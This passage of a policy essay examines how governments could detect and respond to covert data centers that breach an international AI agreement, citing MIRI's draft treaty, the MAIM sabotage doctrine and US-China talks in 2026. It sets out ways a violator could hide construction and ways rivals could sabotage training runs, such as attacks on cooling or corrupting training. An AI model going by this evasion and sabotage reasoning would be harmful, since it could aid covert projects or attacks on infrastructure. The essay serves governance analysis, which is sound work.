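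An AI violator would find it harder than Iraq did to buy what it needs without being noticed. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. They could switch to a method that used ordinary industrial goods. Nobody has a way to train a frontier model without advanced chips, so a violator can't avoid the most closely watched purchase.

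Data centers also go up much faster than the sites in these cases. American intelligence took about two years to get from the tip about Dayr az Zawr to the photographs that identified the reactor. A secret site that matched the construction speed and computing power of Abilene's first building would have produced a finished model in less than 20 months, before analysts working at that pace had identified the site.

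## What governments can do once a building site is found

A half-built data center violates an agreement only if the agreement regulates construction, so the value of finding one early depends first on which rule the other parties can invoke. The table shows how four possible rules would apply to a secret copy of Abilene's first building. The original took 483 days to build and could have completed the example training run of 5×10^26 FLOP in another 114 days.

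| Rule | When the breach begins | Time left before the run ends | What the discoverer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large sites | When land clearing starts | 597 days | That the building is a large computing site |
| Ban on undeclared clusters | When enough chips are in place | About 200 days | That the chips are there |
| Cap on a country's total capacity | When its chips exceed the cap | About 200 days or less | How many chips the country has at all its sites |
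| Training limit of 10^26 FLOP | 23 days into the run | 91 days | What the chips are computing |

A notice rule gives governments the most time, but its drafters would have to choose between a power limit and a chip limit. Outsiders can estimate power from the substation and generators before any chips arrive, whereas the planned number of chips appears only in the owner's documents. But a power limit allows more computing as chips improve. A 25 MW site can hold about 19,000 H100s, which would take two years to finish the example run. With newer chips that draw 0.5 kilowatts per H100e, the same site could finish in under ten months. The owner could also split the cluster among several buildings that each stay below the limit.

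### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* regulates chips rather than buildings. Its limit is very low, covering any set of AI chips, in one place or linked together, with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Article V allows such clusters only in facilities that a government has declared to the agreement's technical body. Governments have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of locations and chips, which they must update at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body has to approve the move.

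At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to stay off the register poses little threat. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in seven hours. Other governments would have to act before the cluster starts to prevent any breach. They might still prevent a dangerous model by acting later, because the limit is deliberately cautious. DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese model, took about three times the limit to train.

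An empty data hall does not breach Article V, even if chillers are already installed outside. Article I forbids governments to "seek to develop" superintelligence, which could cover an unfinished secret site, but only if the accuser can show what the owner plans to do there. Once unauthorized training has exceeded the limits, the accuser no longer has to prove intent, because Article II treats such training as an attempt to build superintelligence. A duty to report new sites as soon as the decision to build is made, like the modified Code 3.1 for nuclear plants, would let the dispute begin much earlier.

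The 120-day registration period is another weakness, because xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in almost exactly that time. A state could convert a factory during those months, and other parties would have trouble proving a breach of Article V before the deadline.

The draft lets a party request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must approve the inspection, and it acts only by consensus. On its own, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own site. The draft also expects both governments to run their own verification efforts, so they would still have some information during a deadlock, but inspectors might not be able to enter the site. An agreement could avoid this problem by letting inspections go ahead unless most members objected.

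If a government persists in a violation, the response starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project. The draft commits its parties to a dispute procedure meant to prevent unnecessary "protective actions". In an essay on covert projects, MIRI describes the most extreme response as destroying AI infrastructure, even if the owner would see that as grounds for military retaliation. The essay assumes that leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Leaders who thought the danger smaller or more distant would presumably stop at much milder measures.

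### What the discoverer has to prove

An accuser has to prove different things as construction proceeds. During groundwork, it has to show that the building is for computing at all, which probably takes evidence from a supplier's order or an insider. Once the cooling and power equipment is in place, that purpose is fairly clear, but the owner can say that the site will serve ordinary cloud customers. The dispute turns to the number of chips after they arrive, and to what they compute once they start running. Outsiders can hardly establish what the chips compute without the owner's records.

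An unfinished building is also ambiguous because its use lies in the future. Better cameras won't resolve this, since an owner who honestly plans to run finished models can switch to training after the building opens.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it intends to do. Let F be the cost of acting against an innocent site and M the cost of leaving a guilty one alone. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p that the site is guilty satisfies

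p > F / (F + M)

If missing a secret site is 50 times as bad as inspecting an innocent one, requesting an inspection makes sense when the probability that a site is secret is above 2 percent. If bombing an innocent site is nine times as bad as leaving a secret one alone, the attacker needs to be 90 percent sure. These ratios are invented, but they illustrate why inspections and attacks need different standards of proof. In the earlier example of one secret site among 1,000 projects, a satellite flag gave a probability of 4 percent, and an insider's report raised it to 69 percent. The flag alone would justify an inspection, but adding the report would still not justify an attack.

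Inspections do little harm only if governments treat them as routine. In that example, 20 of the 21 flagged sites are false positives, and their owners would have to show foreigners around buildings that may contain commercial secrets. A government that publicly accused all of them would also find it harder to convince others when it found the real one. An annual quota of visits that need no stated reason would reduce both problems, because a request would no longer imply an accusation.

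Inspectors in an unfinished hall can check whether the pipes and power lines suit 100-kilowatt racks or 10-kilowatt ones, and they can ask for drawings and equipment orders. They can't check what the owner intends to run, but this may matter less if the owner limits the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a design in which small groups of chips, 128 for example, have fast links to one another but very slow links to the rest, which is enough for inference but not for a large training run. If the owner agrees to declare the site and build it this way, inspectors can monitor what might otherwise have become a secret cluster.

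A refusal is also evidence, though not conclusive. Suppose 90 percent of guilty owners refuse a visit and 20 percent of innocent ones do, perhaps because the site is military. A refusal would then raise the probability of guilt from 4 to 17 percent, or from 69 to 91 percent. It therefore counts most against an owner who is already under strong suspicion. A violator may instead accept the visit but delay it to move chips elsewhere.

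Asking for a visit also reveals to the builder that somebody has found the site. If the request depends on an informant, the builder may be able to work out who it was. Governments can reduce these risks by using a secret tip only to decide where to point a satellite, then basing the accusation on the image. They can also show evidence in private. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council share sensitive information with other parties it invites to a debate. But if one of the two founding members accuses the other, the accused sits on the council and would see everything the accuser presented there. An intelligence service might reasonably prefer to keep watching, as several did for years at Fordow, but each month of watching leaves less time to respond.

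### Responses before and after the chips start

Most responses work differently once training has begun.

| Response | Before the chips arrive | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Shows what the building can hold | Can show what the chips are doing, but does not stop them |
| Withholding chips or equipment | Can leave the hall empty if the builder has no stockpile | Hinders only repairs and expansion |
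| Sanctions | Have many months to change the builder's mind | Mostly punish a run that will finish anyway |
| Sabotage | Can delay deliveries or damage transformers | Can spoil the run or shut down the cooling |
| Force | Destroys a building, while the chips are elsewhere | Destroys the chips, but perhaps not every copy of the model |

Withholding chips is the mildest response that can physically prevent a training run, and it needs no access to the site. Under MIRI's draft agreement, withholding legal chips would be almost automatic, because the technical body would have no reason to approve a shipment to an undeclared building. Without an agreement, the effect depends on how much the builder still buys abroad. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions in mid-November 2026, including those on computing power that Chinese entities rent in other countries. In a Reuters report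 carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under license, while it tried to develop its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of this leverage. Withholding new chips also can't stop a builder from using chips it has in storage.

Governments can also embargo electrical equipment, but builders of fast sites order their transformers early. An embargo that starts when satellite images show land being cleared may come after the transformers have been delivered.

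A government considering force may do better to wait until the chips are installed. An attack on an empty building costs the owner little, and the chips can go to another site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an attack just after installation would destroy chips worth about $3 billion, at the $30,000 each assumed earlier, and a state under inspection might be unable to replace them. Waiting would also give the attacker better evidence. But training may start only weeks after the chips arrive, and a government that misjudges the date could strike after the owner has moved a copy of the model elsewhere.

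A power cut stops a training run, but the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. To set the project back for long, an attacker has to damage the hardware, destroy the saved checkpoints or corrupt the training in a way that nobody notices for weeks.

MIRI acknowledges that with so many chips in existence, other governments would have little time to stop one that openly abandons the agreement. If states dismantled the chips and the plants that make them, such a government might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and relies on concentrating them in known places where other governments could disable them.

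### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists think governments could deter a dangerous project without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost it, so a state that saw one coming would disable the project rather than wait. On this argument, no government has good reason to race for dominance, because each can expect rivals to disable its project.

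Proponents argue that a threat to attack a data center is credible because attacking one is much easier than protecting it. The attacker can start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and bomb the site if these fail. The most extreme steps are attacks on many data centers and threats against targets unrelated to AI. No defense currently protects an above-ground building from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and opponents could sabotage the work throughout.

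A longer build also gives others more time to find the site. If an ordinary site takes 16 to 21 months, an underground one would take four to nine years on these estimates. At the 2 percent monthly discovery rate assumed for a careful builder, the chance of discovery would rise from about 30 percent to between 62 and 88 percent.

Even covert sabotage that only makes chips fail more often can delay a training run. If it lowered utilization from 40 to 30 percent, the example run on 100,000 H100s would take 193 days instead of 145. On 500,000 H100s, the run would take 39 days instead of 29, a delay of only ten days when there is the least time to act.

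Deterrence by sabotage depends on detection as heavily as a treaty does, and detection is the weakest part of the argument for it. Hendrycks and colleagues assert that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, but the evidence from Ajman, Horinger and Yongbyon suggests that satellites are far better at measuring a known site than at finding a hidden one. The threat of sabotage also gives a rival a reason to hide its sites, or at least to build more of them than it needs.

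Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. The paper recommends attacks that leave few signs, because training often goes wrong by itself and the victim may not suspect sabotage. But a government that blames a software error learns nothing about its rival's resolve. To deter anyone, the attacker has to make its willingness to attack known, which gives up some of the diplomatic cover that makes covert sabotage attractive.

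The most serious danger is that a government attacks a lawful site. Without an agreed limit, each side decides for itself which projects are destabilizing, and an unfinished building provides very little evidence. The paper proposes inspections. It predicts that the threat of sabotage will give governments enough leverage to demand access, and suggests that AI systems might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies. Inspections are sensible, but they would again require most of the apparatus of a treaty. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because it would lack both verification and the threat of force, but MIRI's draft includes both. The draft also adds a written limit, so the owner knows in advance what will provoke a response.

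Neither approach does much about groups that don't respond to such threats. A reader of MIRI's essay asked how an agreement would stop a drug cartel that wanted superintelligence. A member of MIRI's team replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling and that few people know how to build frontier models. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on chip controls for these groups, because they think deterrence works only between rational governments.

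### Two timelines

The two examples below apply the timing test, counting months from the first visible work. The delays are invented, but the building times are close to those of an ordinary new site and a very fast conversion.

| | Slow build | Fast conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 20 | 4 |
| Training | + 3 | + 3 |
| Detection | − 6 | − 3 |
| Dispute | − 6 | − 6 |
| Response | − 2 | − 2 |
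| Margin | 9 to spare | 4 too late |

Building time accounts for the difference between the cases, but the verifier can't control it. Of the delays that governments do control, the dispute matters most. In the fast case, governments would still be a month late if they detected the work on its first day, and two months late if they responded instantly. Only a shorter dispute would be enough by itself. Cutting it from six months to one would leave a month to spare.

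In the slow case, there is time for a dispute of up to 15 months. Whoever found the site could also use some of the nine spare months to wait for the cooling equipment to be installed, which would strengthen the accusation. But a dispute as long as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar would still end about five years after the model was finished.

These margins assume that the dispute can start as soon as somebody detects the site, which requires a notice rule. Without that rule, the same satellite images would lead to a later response. If the agreement bans only undeclared clusters, and the chips arrive three months before the site opens, the dispute in the slow case cannot start until month 17. The response would then come in month 25, two months too late. If the agreement limits only training, the dispute starts in month 20 at the earliest, and the response is at least five months too late.

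Drafters could shorten the dispute by requiring work to stop until it is resolved. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body pause training runs that it monitors, and the same power could apply to building sites. If governments needed one month to agree on a halt, they could still interrupt a fast conversion. A violator might ignore the order, but satellite images can show whether construction continues much more easily than they can show what a building is for. Defying the order would itself be a breach, and proving it would take less time than proving the building's purpose. Innocent owners would sometimes lose months of work, so they would probably want compensation.

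### Where diplomacy stands

Negotiations between the United States and China have not yet covered building sites. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel to report AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in terminology; the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

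On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help the two sides agree on which models are dangerous, but they would not reveal who was building a cluster.

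Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks, while Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The incident channel still lacked details that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own round of talks in November.

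Back in Washington after visiting China, Trump spoke of joint safeguards but also said he would not let American companies build data centers overseas, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If he followed through, an inspectorate would have fewer countries to watch for new American-owned sites.

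The incident channel is the closest thing the United States and China have to a place for raising concerns about a suspicious building. The quoted texts don't define an incident, so either country could in principle use the channel to ask about an unexplained site without first signing a treaty. The other country would have no duty to answer or to let anyone in.
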